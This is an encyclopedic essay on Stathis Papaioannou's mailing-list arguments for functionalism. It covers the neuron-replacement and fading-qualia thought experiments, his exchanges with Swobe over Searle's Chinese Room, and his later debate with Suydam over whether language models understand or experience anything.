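# Stathis Papaioannou's functionalist arguments on machine consciousness and mind uploading

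## The argument from replacing neurons

Stathis Papaioannou has argued for many years on public mailing lists that whatever reproduces the working of a brain also reproduces its experience. He makes these arguments mostly in short replies to other members of two lists, extropy-chat and the everything-list. Extropy-chat succeeded the Extropians list, which a member quoted by Gracchus (2001) in *Re: Herding Extropycats* described as a forum for people who follow the work of Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and similar technologists. Members of the everything-list discuss theories that every possible universe exists, and their threads about consciousness often extend into physics.

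Papaioannou defends functionalism, the view that a mental state is fixed by what it does in a system, whatever the system's material, or substrate. Computationalism is the narrower view that the relevant working of the brain is computation, so a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. They are the hard case for functionalism because it seems easy to imagine all the functions of a mind going on without them. A philosophical zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. A partial zombie lacks only one kind of experience, such as vision, yet behaves and believes as if nothing were missing. Papaioannou's case for functionalism rests on the claim that partial zombies are absurd.

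### From the robot surgeon to fading qualia

The idea of replacing a brain with a machine piece by piece is older than the lists' discussions of it. The roboticist Moravec used it in his book *Mind Children* (1988), in which, according to a summary in the magazine The New Atlantis, a future "robot surgeon" probes the patient's brain a few neurons at a time. Moravec was interested in uploading, or reproducing a person's mind on a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers turned the same kind of operation into an argument about experience, and Papaioannou credits this version. Chalmers cites earlier discussions of the scenario by Zenon Pylyshyn and Steven Savitt, from as early as 1980.

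Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of "organizational invariance", according to which any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation specifies its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, but not what the components are made of. The grain must be fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that describing a brain at the level of single neurons is probably enough.

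Opponents of the principle had relied on outlandish examples. Ned Block observed that the population of China might be organised in the same way as a brain, and thought it would be bizarre if this produced a group mind. Chalmers replies that it is just as odd for a mass of neurons to produce experience, but it does. Since intuition favours neither side, he tries a different argument.

Suppose that Robot, a silicon copy of Chalmers with the same functional organisation, feels nothing. Imagine a series of beings between the two. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, and tiny transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into input for the chip and convert its output back. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and connect to each other directly. The series continues until no neurons are left. Every being in it behaves as Chalmers does, because each chip affects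 its neighbours in the same way as the neuron it replaced.

If experience is present at one end of the series and absent at the other, it must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron, or a few molecules in a finer version of the series, eliminates an entire field of experience. Chalmers calls this a brute discontinuity of a kind found in no known fundamental law. If it fades, then halfway along the series a being called Joe watches a basketball game and sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red. Joe says that the red is vivid and, at least if judging is a matter of function, also judges that it is, though nothing is wrong with his reasoning. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experiences, and concludes that Joe's never faded. In that case, Robot is conscious too.

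### Papaioannou's statement of June 2020

Papaioannou set out the argument in five steps in 2017 and returned to it in June 2020 in reply to a question on the everything-list. Resch (2020), in *Is functionalism/computationalism unfalsifiable?*, imagined a biological brain and an exact computer emulation of it, both receiving the same input. If the nerves of the back are stimulated, both will describe the pain in identical sentences. Resch asked whether any outside test could show that the emulation feels nothing.

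Papaioannou answered that we cannot know whether a given entity is conscious, but we can know that if it is, its functional equivalent is conscious too. Brent Meeker, another member, pointed out that each of us knows of at least one conscious entity, and Papaioannou added the qualification "other than oneself". Because the claim is conditional, it does not help someone who meets a robot for the first time and wonders whether it feels anything. Meeker complained about this, since Resch had asked how to recognise consciousness in a whole entity. Papaioannou did not claim to have a method for that.

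The argument depends heavily on the term "functional equivalent", which Papaioannou explained with the example of a computer whose copper wires are replaced with silver ones. The metals differ in conductivity, but the engineer chooses the replacement so that the difference does not affect how the computer works, and the user notices nothing. Meeker objected that the difference might be harmless 99.9 per cent of the time and then matter, or that the silver might corrode differently and cause trouble in twenty years. A wire that failed in either way would never have been an equivalent in Papaioannou's sense, so the objection does not refute his definition. It does show how demanding the definition is, since the new part must give its neighbours the same outputs for every input it could receive.

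Papaioannou then moved from wires to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Without it, the subject staggers into furniture and cries out about being blind. If an implant replaces it, handling the same input and sending the same output to the remaining tissue, the subject's leg muscles and vocal cords receive their normal signals. The subject walks round the room without trouble and says, "I can see everything normally, I feel just the same as before". Papaioannou remarked that everything up to this point follows from the assumptions. The open question is whether the subject has visual qualia. If not, the subject is blind but behaves normally in every respect, including in conversation about what it is like to see.

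Such a person would either not notice the blindness or notice it but be unable to say so, while their body went on saying by itself that all was well. Papaioannou mentioned both possibilities. The philosopher John Searle had taken the second seriously, in a passage Chalmers quotes, where a patient wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind" but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers objects that the patient's horror would involve new beliefs and desires, which need some change in the brain's processing to sustain them, and by hypothesis there has been none. The objection is especially strong against a single implant, because all the tissue outside it is still biological and receives its usual signals, so whatever formed the subject's beliefs before the operation still forms the same ones.

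The remaining possibility is unnoticed blindness. Papaioannou judged partial zombies to be worse than full ones. A full zombie may be strange, but it has no experience to be mistaken about, while a partial zombie is a conscious, clear-thinking person who sees nothing but sincerely believes they can see. If that is possible, any of us might be completely blind now. Papaioannou concluded that there would then be "nothing left" of the notion of qualia, because even if we cannot define them or test for them, we should at least know whether we have them.

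Someone could avoid partial zombies by supposing that all experience stops at once at some stage of the replacement. Papaioannou granted that this is logically possible, but said the patient would then be fully conscious until the surgeons reached one special glutamate receptor (a protein that responds to one of the brain's chemical signals) in one special neuron of the left parietal lobe, or until they had replaced "exactly 35.54876%" of the neurons. The absurdly precise figure illustrates Chalmers's objection that any such threshold would be arbitrary.

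### Blindsight, Anton syndrome and Meeker's objections

Meeker asked whether blindsight was already a case of partial zombiehood. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex, can respond to things in front of them while insisting that they see nothing. Papaioannou replied that they behave as if they can see but don't believe they can, whereas people with Anton syndrome believe they can see even though their behaviour shows that they can't. A partial zombie would behave as if it could see and believe that it could, but have no visual experience.

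Meeker objected that "partial zombie" ought to mean someone like the blindsight patient, who has the function without the qualia, whereas Papaioannou's creature is a total zombie with respect to vision. Their disagreement is partly about what the term means. Blindsight itself favours Papaioannou, because the patients' beliefs follow their experience, and they report that their visual qualia are gone. Anton syndrome is a harder case for him. These patients bump into things, unlike partial zombies, but his premise concerned knowledge, and they don't know they are blind.

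Meeker next objected that experience need not disappear all at once, since people can lose particular abilities. Some people can no longer recognise faces after a brain injury, and the range of hearing shrinks with age. Meeker's own mother, at 95, lost colour vision in one eye. Meeker also asked how you would know if you had lost the quale of empathy, and whether it could simply arise less and less often. These losses are real, and a person might well not notice the loss of empathy, but each one changes what the person can do. Someone who cannot recognise faces fails to greet friends, and someone with less empathy treats people differently. Chalmers makes the same point about falling asleep and about a dog's poorer sense of colour, where experience and discrimination decline together. None of Meeker's examples counts against the argument, because none shows experience fading while everything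 else stays exactly the same.

Meeker's better objection was that a replacement part might produce different qualia, or produce them only under certain conditions, whereas Papaioannou had assumed that it would produce either the old qualia or none. Papaioannou answered that the qualia could then change to any degree while the subject still behaved as before and reported no change. Meeker suggested a subject whose eyesight had been replaced by a combination of sonar and radar, and whose answers were as close to normal as a colour-blind person's. Papaioannou replied that some test would expose the difference, such as picking out a number in a coloured pattern or asking the subject, and he questioned in what sense the qualia would have changed if no test could.

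That last question goes further than the replacement argument supports. If an undetectable change in qualia is meaningless, then functional equivalents have the same qualia almost by definition, and there is no need to imagine replacing neurons. Chalmers is more careful, conceding in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that the fading qualia argument does not rule out a silicon twin who sees blue where the original sees red, because the twin's experiences keep their structure and the twin is not badly wrong about them. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a second thought experiment, in which the replacement happens in ten stages. Ten unnoticeable steps could not get from red to blue, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Chalmers then imagines installing the silicon circuit responsible for that difference in the original brain as a backup, with a switch. Each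 flip of the switch would change how the person sees an apple from red to blue or back, yet the person would notice nothing, because their functional organisation would not have changed.

Papaioannou's position needs this "dancing qualia" argument as its answer, and Papaioannou's example is already close to it, because the subject is the same person before and after an operation. Chalmers originally thought it the stronger of the two arguments, but according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), he now prefers the fading qualia argument. Meeker's suggestion is therefore harder to dismiss than the suggestion that the implant leaves the subject blind.

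### Whether we must know our own qualia

Both thought experiments rely on the premise that a person can tell whether experience is present and whether it has changed. Resch recognized this in the thread, writing that Papaioannou's conclusion holds if we assume that both fading qualia and suddenly disappearing qualia are impossible. Without these assumptions, we can say only that nobody can disprove that the functional equivalent is conscious. Papaioannou answered that such qualia were "Not logically impossible, but absurd", and admitted that absurdity is hard to define. Chalmers is equally open about this limitation, and offers the thought experiments as a plausibility argument that makes the opposing view harder to accept.

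The argument is a reduction to absurdity in a loose sense. A strict reductio derives a contradiction from the assumption under attack. If we assume that a part could keep its function and lose its experience, it follows that a person could be blind but believe they can see. This is a contradiction only if we add the premise that nobody could be in such a state. Someone who rejects that premise can still believe that zombies are possible.

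Anton syndrome, in which blind patients deny that they are blind, is a good reason to reject the premise in the form Papaioannou gave it. Chalmers uses a narrower premise, that beings whose rational faculties are intact do not make such mistakes. Patients with Anton syndrome are not fully rational, but Joe, the subject of Chalmers's thought experiment, is. Block, as Mogensen reports, has questioned whether Joe is that healthy, since his introspection is failing completely. Saying that nothing can be wrong with Joe because his functional organisation is normal assumes that health is a matter of functional organisation, which begs the question against someone who thinks the material matters.

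The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who agrees with Block on this, gives a reason to expect the mistake. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he observes that introspection, however it works, must rely on some input. If the silicon parts mimic that input perfectly, they will leave you "none the wiser" as your experience fades. This is a strong, direct challenge to Papaioannou. Our trust in introspection comes from brains with no replaced parts, and replacing neurons with perfect mimics is just the kind of change that could defeat it. But even if introspection can fail in this case, it doesn't follow that "there is nothing left" of qualia. Introspection could still be reliable in most other cases, just as eyesight is good for most purposes even though an expert forgery can deceive it.

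Chalmers has a reply in the case of dancing qualia. The molecules in our own neurons change constantly while the neurons' functions stay the same. If experience depended on such details, our qualia might be dancing now, and our only reason for confidence that they aren't is that we trust ourselves to notice. A critic can answer that one protein molecule is much more like another than a neuron is like a chip. But the critic then needs to explain which material differences matter and why, and Schwitzgebel doesn't do so in his objection. The premise is therefore a reasonable presumption with a known exception, which is less than the "absolute minimum" Papaioannou took it for.

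### Nitric oxide and vagueness

Another objection is that the operation may be impossible. According to Schwitzgebel, Rosa Cao, Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith have argued that a strict functional duplicate of a neuron probably cannot be made of silicon. Neurons depend on many low-level mechanisms, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide gas through the surrounding tissue, and reproducing these may require reproducing the chemistry. In the working-paper version of *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) draws on Cao to raise a related worry about the intermediate stages, in which living neurons and silicon parts would have to interact properly.

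None of this contradicts Papaioannou's claim in June 2020 that a functional equivalent of a conscious being would be conscious. That could be true even if no such equivalent exists in silicon, or anywhere. Chalmers says the same of organizational invariance. The objection does matter when the argument is used to show that computers could have minds, because that requires an equivalent that someone can actually build. The objection is weaker against Papaioannou's visual implant than against Chalmers's single chips. The implant has to match the original only where it meets the remaining tissue, so it would need to release and detect nitric oxide at its edges, but inside it a calculation could replace the gas.

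Despite these criticisms, Schwitzgebel does not think that consciousness requires neurons. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species with substantially different substrates, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if only ours had experiences. Schwitzgebel (2026) writes that he and Pober disagree about whether this conclusion extends to computer chips.

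Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the operation for the sake of argument but disputes that consciousness must either fade or vanish suddenly. If consciousness essentially is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water essentially is H2O, there is presumably no sharp answer to how much of the active matter must be neural for the activity to count as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it bit by bit with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze stands on the pedestal, though it is never a bronze of anyone else. If the beings in Chalmers's series are numbered from 1 to *n*, and E is the vivid experience of the basketball game, then it is true that the early beings have E, false that the last ones do, and neither true nor false for those in between. There is no number *i* of which we can truly say that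 being *i* has E and being *i* + 1 lacks it, so nothing disappears suddenly. Nor does any being have a pale version of E. Joe is not wrong about a dim experience, because it is indeterminate whether Joe is having any experience.

This answers the point about the 35.54876 per cent, but not obviously the case of the visual implant. If the surgeons begin by replacing all and only the neurons that encode visual information, vision seems to be determinately gone while hearing and touch remain, which is exactly Papaioannou's partial zombie. Mogensen admits that the argument would then be "alive and kicking", and so needs a further assumption, holism, which holds that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the whole original experience, including sight, remains if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and otherwise none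 of it does.

Holism is controversial, though Chalmers accepts it. According to the main rival scientific theories, activity in one region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, and people may have experiences that they cannot introspect. That possibility also undermines Papaioannou's premise, in a different way. But Papaioannou could welcome one consequence of holism. By Mogensen's own account, a patient whose visual cortex has been replaced with silicon still has visual experiences if the implant is small enough for the whole to count as brain activity. Mogensen's argument blocks only the further step from that patient to one with no neurons left.

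## Whether symbols can carry meaning: Searle's Chinese Room and language models

Long before the exchange with Resch and Meeker, Papaioannou had used the replacement argument against Gordon Swobe, another member of extropy-chat. In December 2009 and January 2010, Swobe defended John Searle's view that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. They argued more about the meaning of words than about colours and pains, and Swobe came to question Papaioannou's assumption that a machine could do everything a neuron does.

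### The Chinese Room

In a thought experiment published in 1980, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes according to the rules and passes out correct answers, so they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. In Scientific American (1990), Searle concluded that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a digital computer understand it either, because the computer also only manipulates symbols. He rejects strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, but accepts weak AI, in which the computer only simulates a mind's behaviour.

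The most common answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that the man is only one part, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Others suggest that the memorised program would create a second mind that understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. When Almond (2009) put this to him in an interview, Searle called it a "desperate maneuver", because the second mind would have no way to attach meanings to the symbols either. But here Searle assumes that nobody can get meaning from manipulating symbols, which is the point in dispute.

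### Swobe's three premises

Swobe (2009), in *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, set out Searle's reasoning in three premises:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic: they operate on symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

Searle concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. Papaioannou objected that Searle assumed what he was trying to prove. Swobe answered that no premise says programs are *merely* formal, so something other than syntax might still give them semantics. He jokingly offered a fourth premise, in which Zeus so loved the Extropians that he gave programs semantics. Anyone who accepted the first three premises and wanted to refute Searle would need a serious premise in its place.

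Papaioannou replied that the third premise might be false. His evidence was that "all my brain does is manipulate information", yet he feels that he understands things. He added that people used to take it as axiomatic that matter could not give rise to understanding. Some academics side with him. Rapaport (2017), for example, argues that syntax does suffice for semantics.

Swobe was right that no single premise contains the conclusion, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise about syntax, and Searle would reject Papaioannou's evidence against that premise. Two days earlier, Swobe had quoted Searle's answer to people who propose simulating a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse. Searle has the man in the room operate a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the right answer comes out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand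 Chinese, so the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the brain's "causal properties", its ability to produce mental states. If Searle is right, Papaioannou's brain does more than manipulate information, and Papaioannou can't refute that by observing that he understands things.

On 24 December Papaioannou tried another approach, arguing that a computer runs a program only under someone's interpretation, just as constellations look like animals only to people who see them that way. Searle holds much the same view. He told Almond that a pocket calculator computes only relative to an interpreter, while the electrical changes inside it are real whatever anyone thinks. Papaioannou asked whether Swobe would then object to the theory that a computer's mind comes from its physical activity, not its program. Searle had not ruled this out. He told Almond that a machine that computes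 might also think "for some other reason", and that he saw no obstacle in principle to a conscious artificial brain made of completely different materials. The disagreement is therefore about which physical activity is enough to produce a mind, and whether copying the brain's pattern of activity also copies its power to do so.

### A mindless Wernicke's area

Papaioannou's test case was Wernicke's area, a part of the brain needed to understand language. In the same message he imagined replacing it with a device as "unnatural, robotlike" and mindless as possible, which only had to seem normal to the surrounding neurons. If the device understands nothing, the patient should no longer understand language. Yet the rest of the brain receives its usual signals, so the patient can read a sentence, comment on it, respond to it emotionally, and paint a picture or write a poem about it. Papaioannou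 stressed that the patient is not a mindless zombie, because living tissue produces genuine experiences to go with these behaviours. The patient also believes that nothing has changed. He asked how any of us know that we haven't already lost our understanding, if it could be missing in such a case.

Swobe had suggested a gradual alternative in which surgeons might keep the natural neuron and replace only its nucleus, or keep the nucleus and replace only the DNA. Swobe suggested that understanding would become more apparent to the patient as programs drove less of the brain, so perhaps someone with fully artificial neurons would be merely "somewhat dim". Papaioannou replied that Swobe had overlooked the normal neurons. A patient with dimmer thoughts would say dimmer things, which would require some of the surviving neurons to fire differently, and nothing about the device would cause them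 to do so.

This is a harder case for Searle than colour vision. Someone who thinks an implant would remove the experience of red can point to the redness as what is lost. It is much less clear what is lost when a patient reads a sentence with all the usual images, feelings and inferences, and can explain what it means. But Papaioannou wrote that all the patient's thoughts would be normal "except those originating in Wernicke's area". If part of understanding a sentence takes place there, the patient could lose that part while the surrounding tissue worked as before. The example therefore still depends on the premise that a person would notice such a loss.

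### Swobe's best answer

On 28 December Swobe challenged the description of the operation. Papaioannou had supposed, for the sake of argument, that the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, were the seat of consciousness. An artificial neuron would then have to simulate their activity to behave normally. Swobe saw a contradiction in this. If experience arises in the mitochondria and affects how neurons behave, Swobe argued, a program that leaves out the experience also leaves out a cause of that behaviour, so the artificial neurons won't behave normally. Papaioannou had, in Swobe's words, "short-circuited the feedback loop between experience and behavior". Swobe thought the argument might work against an epiphenomenalist, who believes that experience has no effect on behaviour, but Searle firmly rejects epiphenomenalism.

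Papaioannou replied, "I think you've finally understood the problem". If something in the physics of neurons is non-computable, meaning no program could calculate it, computer-driven neurons will not behave like biological ones. He had allowed for this on 12 December in *Wernicke's aphasia and the CRA*, writing that a brain model might have to include every molecule, but should be possible unless something in the brain was fundamentally non-computable. He accepted that Swobe's position was consistent, but it ruled out weak AI as well as strong AI, and Searle accepts weak AI. Papaioannou quoted Searle's statement that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain in the same sense as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. In the interview with Almond, Searle also said that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life.

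Swobe's argument doesn't show that artificial neurons must fail. Even if experience affects what neurons do, something without experience might produce the same effects in another way, as an artificial heart pumps blood without heart muscle. A chip could calculate the signals that a conscious process would have caused, as long as those signals follow computable rules. Experience would still affect what ordinary brains do, so Searle would not have to become an epiphenomenalist. But the artificial neurons would behave normally, and Swobe would again have to explain the patient who believes that nothing is missing. If the signals don't follow computable rules, Swobe is right that the artificial neurons would fail, but Searle is wrong that a computer could simulate the brain.

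Swobe (2010), in *digital simulations, descriptions and copies*, gave another reason to distrust simulations, arguing that copying Microsoft Word from one computer to another produces a second Word, whereas simulating something non-digital produces only a description of it. Swobe's example was that a computer simulation of an old analogue thermostat can't regulate the temperature of your room. Messick (2010), in *The digital nature of thermostats*, disputed the example, citing the thermostat on his own wall. The example is weak, because a simulated thermostat would regulate the room if it were connected to a thermometer and a boiler, and Papaioannou's artificial neurons are connected to the brain in the same way. Searle's own comparison, that simulating digestion doesn't digest a pizza, is better. It works if experience is something the brain produces, as the stomach produces digested food,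 but not if having experiences is a matter of controlling things in the right way, as a thermostat does.

### Penrose and uncomputable physics

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts the conclusion that Swobe's objection leads to. He believes the brain relies on uncomputable physics, and speculates that an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity will explain how this works inside cells. Papaioannou said there was no evidence for this and that most scientists dismissed it, but that it at least had "the merit of consistency".

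| Position | Could a computer reproduce the behaviour (weak AI)? | Would it then have a mind (strong AI)? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes | No |
| Penrose | No | No |
| Functionalism, if the brain is computable | Yes | Yes |

The condition in the last row separates functionalism from computationalism. Papaioannou wrote that uncomputable brain physics would refute computationalism but not functionalism. Engineers might be able to use that physics to build a hypercomputer, a machine that can do what ordinary computers can't, and put it inside artificial neurons. If those neurons behaved like biological ones, consciousness would follow, because the replacement argument depends only on what a part does to its neighbours. Functionalism alone therefore gives us no reason to expect a mind in an ordinary computer. Papaioannou's argument for one also requires the brain to be computable, and he regarded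 whether it is as a scientific question, not a philosophical one.

### The patient who hears their own voice

Swobe doubted that Searle had ever considered an experiment quite like theirs. On 6 January, Papaioannou (2010) quoted a passage, also quoted by Chalmers, from Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In it, silicon gradually replaces a patient's brain. The patient is going blind, but their voice calmly reports a red object. Their conscious experience shrinks, eventually to nothing, while their behaviour stays the same.

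Papaioannou argued that this is possible only if the patient is "doing his thinking with something other than his brain". Chalmers similarly objected that the patient's horror would require some change in the brain's processing. Papaioannou added that Searle can't attribute the new thought to an immaterial soul, because Searle denies that we have one.

The charge is slightly too strong. Searle believes that mental states depend on the brain's causal powers, so he could say that the new thought comes from the altered brain as a whole, including the chips. But this would be a strange position, because replacing living tissue with supposedly mindless parts would have given the patient an extra thought that has no effect on the neurons that control speech. The patient's horror would be the kind of experience with no effects that Searle rejects when he rejects epiphenomenalism. He would do better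 to say that the patient doesn't notice the blindness, which makes the patient a partial zombie. Papaioannou's objection also no longer applies once the patient's experience has disappeared entirely, because nobody is left to have the extra thought.

Papaioannou may also have read the passage too much as a prediction. Searle calls the outcome "more depressing" than "last time", so he was imagining more than one way the operation might go. A case he thinks possible can help him show that behaviour doesn't guarantee consciousness, even if he doesn't expect it to happen. But his own view of the mind still has to allow it.

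In Swobe's version of the operation, a surgeon replaces a damaged Wernicke's area with artificial neurons, finds that the patient still can't understand language, and keeps operating, causing more problems with meaning each time, until the patient can walk but is "semantically brain-dead". Papaioannou asked why the artificial neurons would not be functionally identical to healthy ones, since only something uncomputable in the brain would prevent a surgeon from getting them right.

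### From neurons to whole persons

Language models revived the dispute. In *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics (video interview)* (2023), Swobe and Resch discussed Bender's claim that these models can't understand language because they receive only sequences of characters and predict what comes next. Resch replied that the models had abilities nobody had programmed into them, such as translating languages and writing programs.

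Two months later, on the everything-list, Terren Suydam told Papaioannou that human understanding is rooted in experience, whereas language models learn only how words relate to one another. Papaioannou answered that, for a functionalist, anything that reproduces the behaviour, with the same output for the same input, also reproduces the experience. Suydam objected that people normally make this claim about neurons, not whole agents, and that applying it to ChatGPT because it talks like a human stretched functionalism "past its breaking point". Papaioannou replied that Chalmers's argument about replacing single neurons could be extended to replacing any part of the brain, and then the whole brain or person, with a functionally equivalent "black box".

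Suydam's objection is good. After an operation on Wernicke's area, much of the living brain remains and can still think and form beliefs. If the box replaces those regions too, and eventually the whole brain, it will still say it understands and feels, because it has to give the same outputs. But there may no longer be a conscious person who is wrong about their own experience. If the box feels nothing, it is a full zombie, and Papaioannou himself considered full zombies less absurd than partial ones.

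He could reply by making the box a little larger at a time and asking exactly when the experience is supposed to disappear. This works against someone who says that one special neuron makes the difference, but less well against someone who thinks the processing inside the box matters, because they have a reason to expect experience to be lost as that processing is replaced by something very different. Chalmers's principle covers only systems that share the brain's fine-grained organisation, which a black box may not have.

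In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Pelczar describes a version of Blockhead, an imaginary being based on an idea of Ned Block's, whose brain is an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment, a computer looks up the incoming sensory signals in one column, finds the signals to send to the muscles in the second, and finds in the third which sheet to open next. The entries ensure that the body always behaves as it would with its original brain. Most functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind, because nothing inside it resembles the brain's processing.

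Pelczar nevertheless thinks that Blockhead would be conscious, and adapts Chalmers's dancing qualia argument to argue for this. In the adapted thought experiment, spreadsheets replace only the visual cortex, and a switch alternates between them and a natural visual cortex. If this made the person's visual experience come and go, they would fail to notice a dramatic change, which Pelczar considers impossible for someone sane and sober. Pelczar then applies the same reasoning to the other kinds of experience.

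The argument assumes that flipping the switch can't change what the person believes. Pelczar defends this with separate arguments that beliefs consist in a brain's inputs and outputs and how the outputs depend on the inputs, whatever happens in between. Papaioannou gave Suydam no such defence. Without one, he has a good case for replacing part of the brain with a black box as long as enough of the original remains to form beliefs, but a much weaker case for replacing all of it.

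Papaioannou was once more cautious. *Searles' Fundamental Error* (Peaty, 2007) quotes a message in which he said he would be almost as sure that a direct analogue of a human brain in another material was conscious as he would be about a human being. He would not be confident that a machine with a completely different configuration was conscious, and he would bet that it was "at least" differently conscious. This position fits the replacement argument better than it fits his 2023 claim about whole persons.

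Even in 2023 he did not claim that ChatGPT had human experiences. He told Suydam that to have human-like consciousness, a system would need to reproduce all of a human's input and output behaviour, not just conversation. He added that in principle he didn't see why a language model couldn't have "some other type of phenomenal experience". But the replacement argument gives no reason to think it does, because a language model isn't a functional equivalent of anything we already know to be conscious.

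### Symbols all the way down

Suydam also accused Papaioannou of ignoring the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get meaning from something besides other symbols. Papaioannou replied that he had never been grounded in anything himself. He said he had grown up associating one symbol with another, and that it was "symbols all the way down". Suydam asked whether the smell of his grandmother's kitchen was a symbol. Papaioannou said yes, because he couldn't look behind his sense data to check that there was a real grandmother and a real kitchen.

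This doesn't answer Suydam, who claimed that symbols must eventually stand for something felt. Papaioannou may be unable to prove that the kitchen exists, but he can still smell it. Stevan Harnad, who introduced the term "symbol grounding", makes the objection more precise in *Vector Grounding?*. He distinguishes direct grounding, in one's own experience, from indirect grounding, through other people's descriptions of theirs. We can learn many words indirectly, but only if we have grounded enough others directly. Otherwise we are on an "ungrounded dictionary-go-round", like someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

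One response is to give the computer a body with cameras, microphones and limbs, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the robot reply and lists Harnad among those who have endorsed a version. Shanahan (2025), who considers what experience a disembodied language model could have, sets aside systems that take in images or use tools. Suydam's description of language models best fits text-only ones, but adding a camera would not satisfy Suydam unless its signals gave the machine experiences.

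Papaioannou and Swobe had reached the same point in 2009. Papaioannou asked what learning the meaning of "dog" could involve other than associating the sound or shape of the word with an image of a dog. Swobe answered that a computer can make that association too, but only a person knows about it. Papaioannou replied that he couldn't see how he could "correctly and consciously" make the association and still not know the meaning. Swobe could agree, since the question was whether a computer ever makes the association consciously.

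Suydam finally asked why a migraine feels bad if it is just a symbol, and why any symbol feels like anything. Suydam said that evolution selects among traits, but that this doesn't explain how the feeling first arose. Papaioannou replied that this seemed more like the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes come with experience, and said, "There is no solution to it." He can admit this without giving up the replacement argument, which is meant to show that experience accompanies certain functions, not why it does. But the admission weakens his claim that grounding isn't a problem. If symbols need felt experience to have meaning, as Suydam believes, associations between symbols can't explain meaning unless they also explain experience.

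Resch pointed out in the thread that Suydam faces the same difficulty with brains. Nobody can find the smell of a kitchen by looking at individual neurons or individual circuits. Resch thought Suydam was describing people by their experiences and machines by their smallest parts, and asked for a theory of why neurons could support consciousness and silicon circuits could not.

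## What the brain is made of: the disputes with Craig Weinberg and Brent Allsop

Both lists had long discussed Resch's question to Suydam about why neurons could support consciousness if silicon circuits could not. Craig Weinberg, on the everything-list, thought a person grows out of a lifetime of experience and can't be assembled from working parts. Brent Allsop, on extropy-chat, thought the redness we experience is a physical property of something in the brain, so a device without it would have no redness. Papaioannou asked both what the patient would notice.

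### The perfect actor

Weinberg (2012), in *Forget Zombies, Let's Talk Torture*, imagined a prisoner whose captors will continue the torture until the prisoner becomes one of them. The prisoner has a "Chalmers device", which reads and predicts the brain activity of everyone in the room and supplies the words, gestures and sobs that convince the captors. Weinberg asked what law limits how good acting can be, so that beyond some point you have to "love Big Brother" in order to seem as if you do.

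Papaioannou granted that a perfect actor might believe the part or might just be acting. A prisoner who fakes a conversion, for example, knows that it is false. But Papaioannou called acting "top-down replacement", and his argument concerned bottom-up replacement, in which surgeons replace part of your brain and neither you nor anyone else notices a difference.

Weinberg answered that acting adds to a person without replacing anything, and that the audience can't tell the difference: "An actor is a zombie being operated by a person." Meeker objected that a replacement part must leave behaviour the same in every circumstance, whereas an actor performs for a particular situation. Weinberg then extended the device to cover all situations, for ever. Meeker replied that such acting would be no different from being, and that if the prisoner could still choose to stop, the behaviour must differ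 in some circumstance. Weinberg then turned the device into an autopilot, a second brain that the prisoner can leave on for good or switch on and off, much as we can take over our own breathing.

Meeker is right about a prisoner who might stop pretending, but not about one who would behave like a sincere convert in every circumstance while privately hating the captors. The example doesn't affect Papaioannou's argument about the visual implant, because the hatred occurs in ordinary brain tissue, and a convert's brain would be doing something else. It is harder to reconcile with his later claim to Suydam that a black box with all of a person's inputs and outputs would have that person's experience, since a prisoner on permanent autopilot has all of a convert's inputs and outputs. Papaioannou could say that the second brain has the convert's experience while the first goes on hating, but in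 2012 he seemed content to say that behaviour alone didn't settle the question.

### Twelve implants and a thirteenth

The second part of Weinberg's post was about burning away regions of the brain with a hot wire. Burning one region takes away speech and burning another causes a coma, but no combination of burns will make a dead person solve a maths problem. A computer with a burned-out motherboard, by contrast, will run again with a new one. This shows that living tissue dies quickly when something vital fails, but not that surgeons couldn't replace a part while the rest was alive. Papaioannou pointed out that medicine already does this with other organs.

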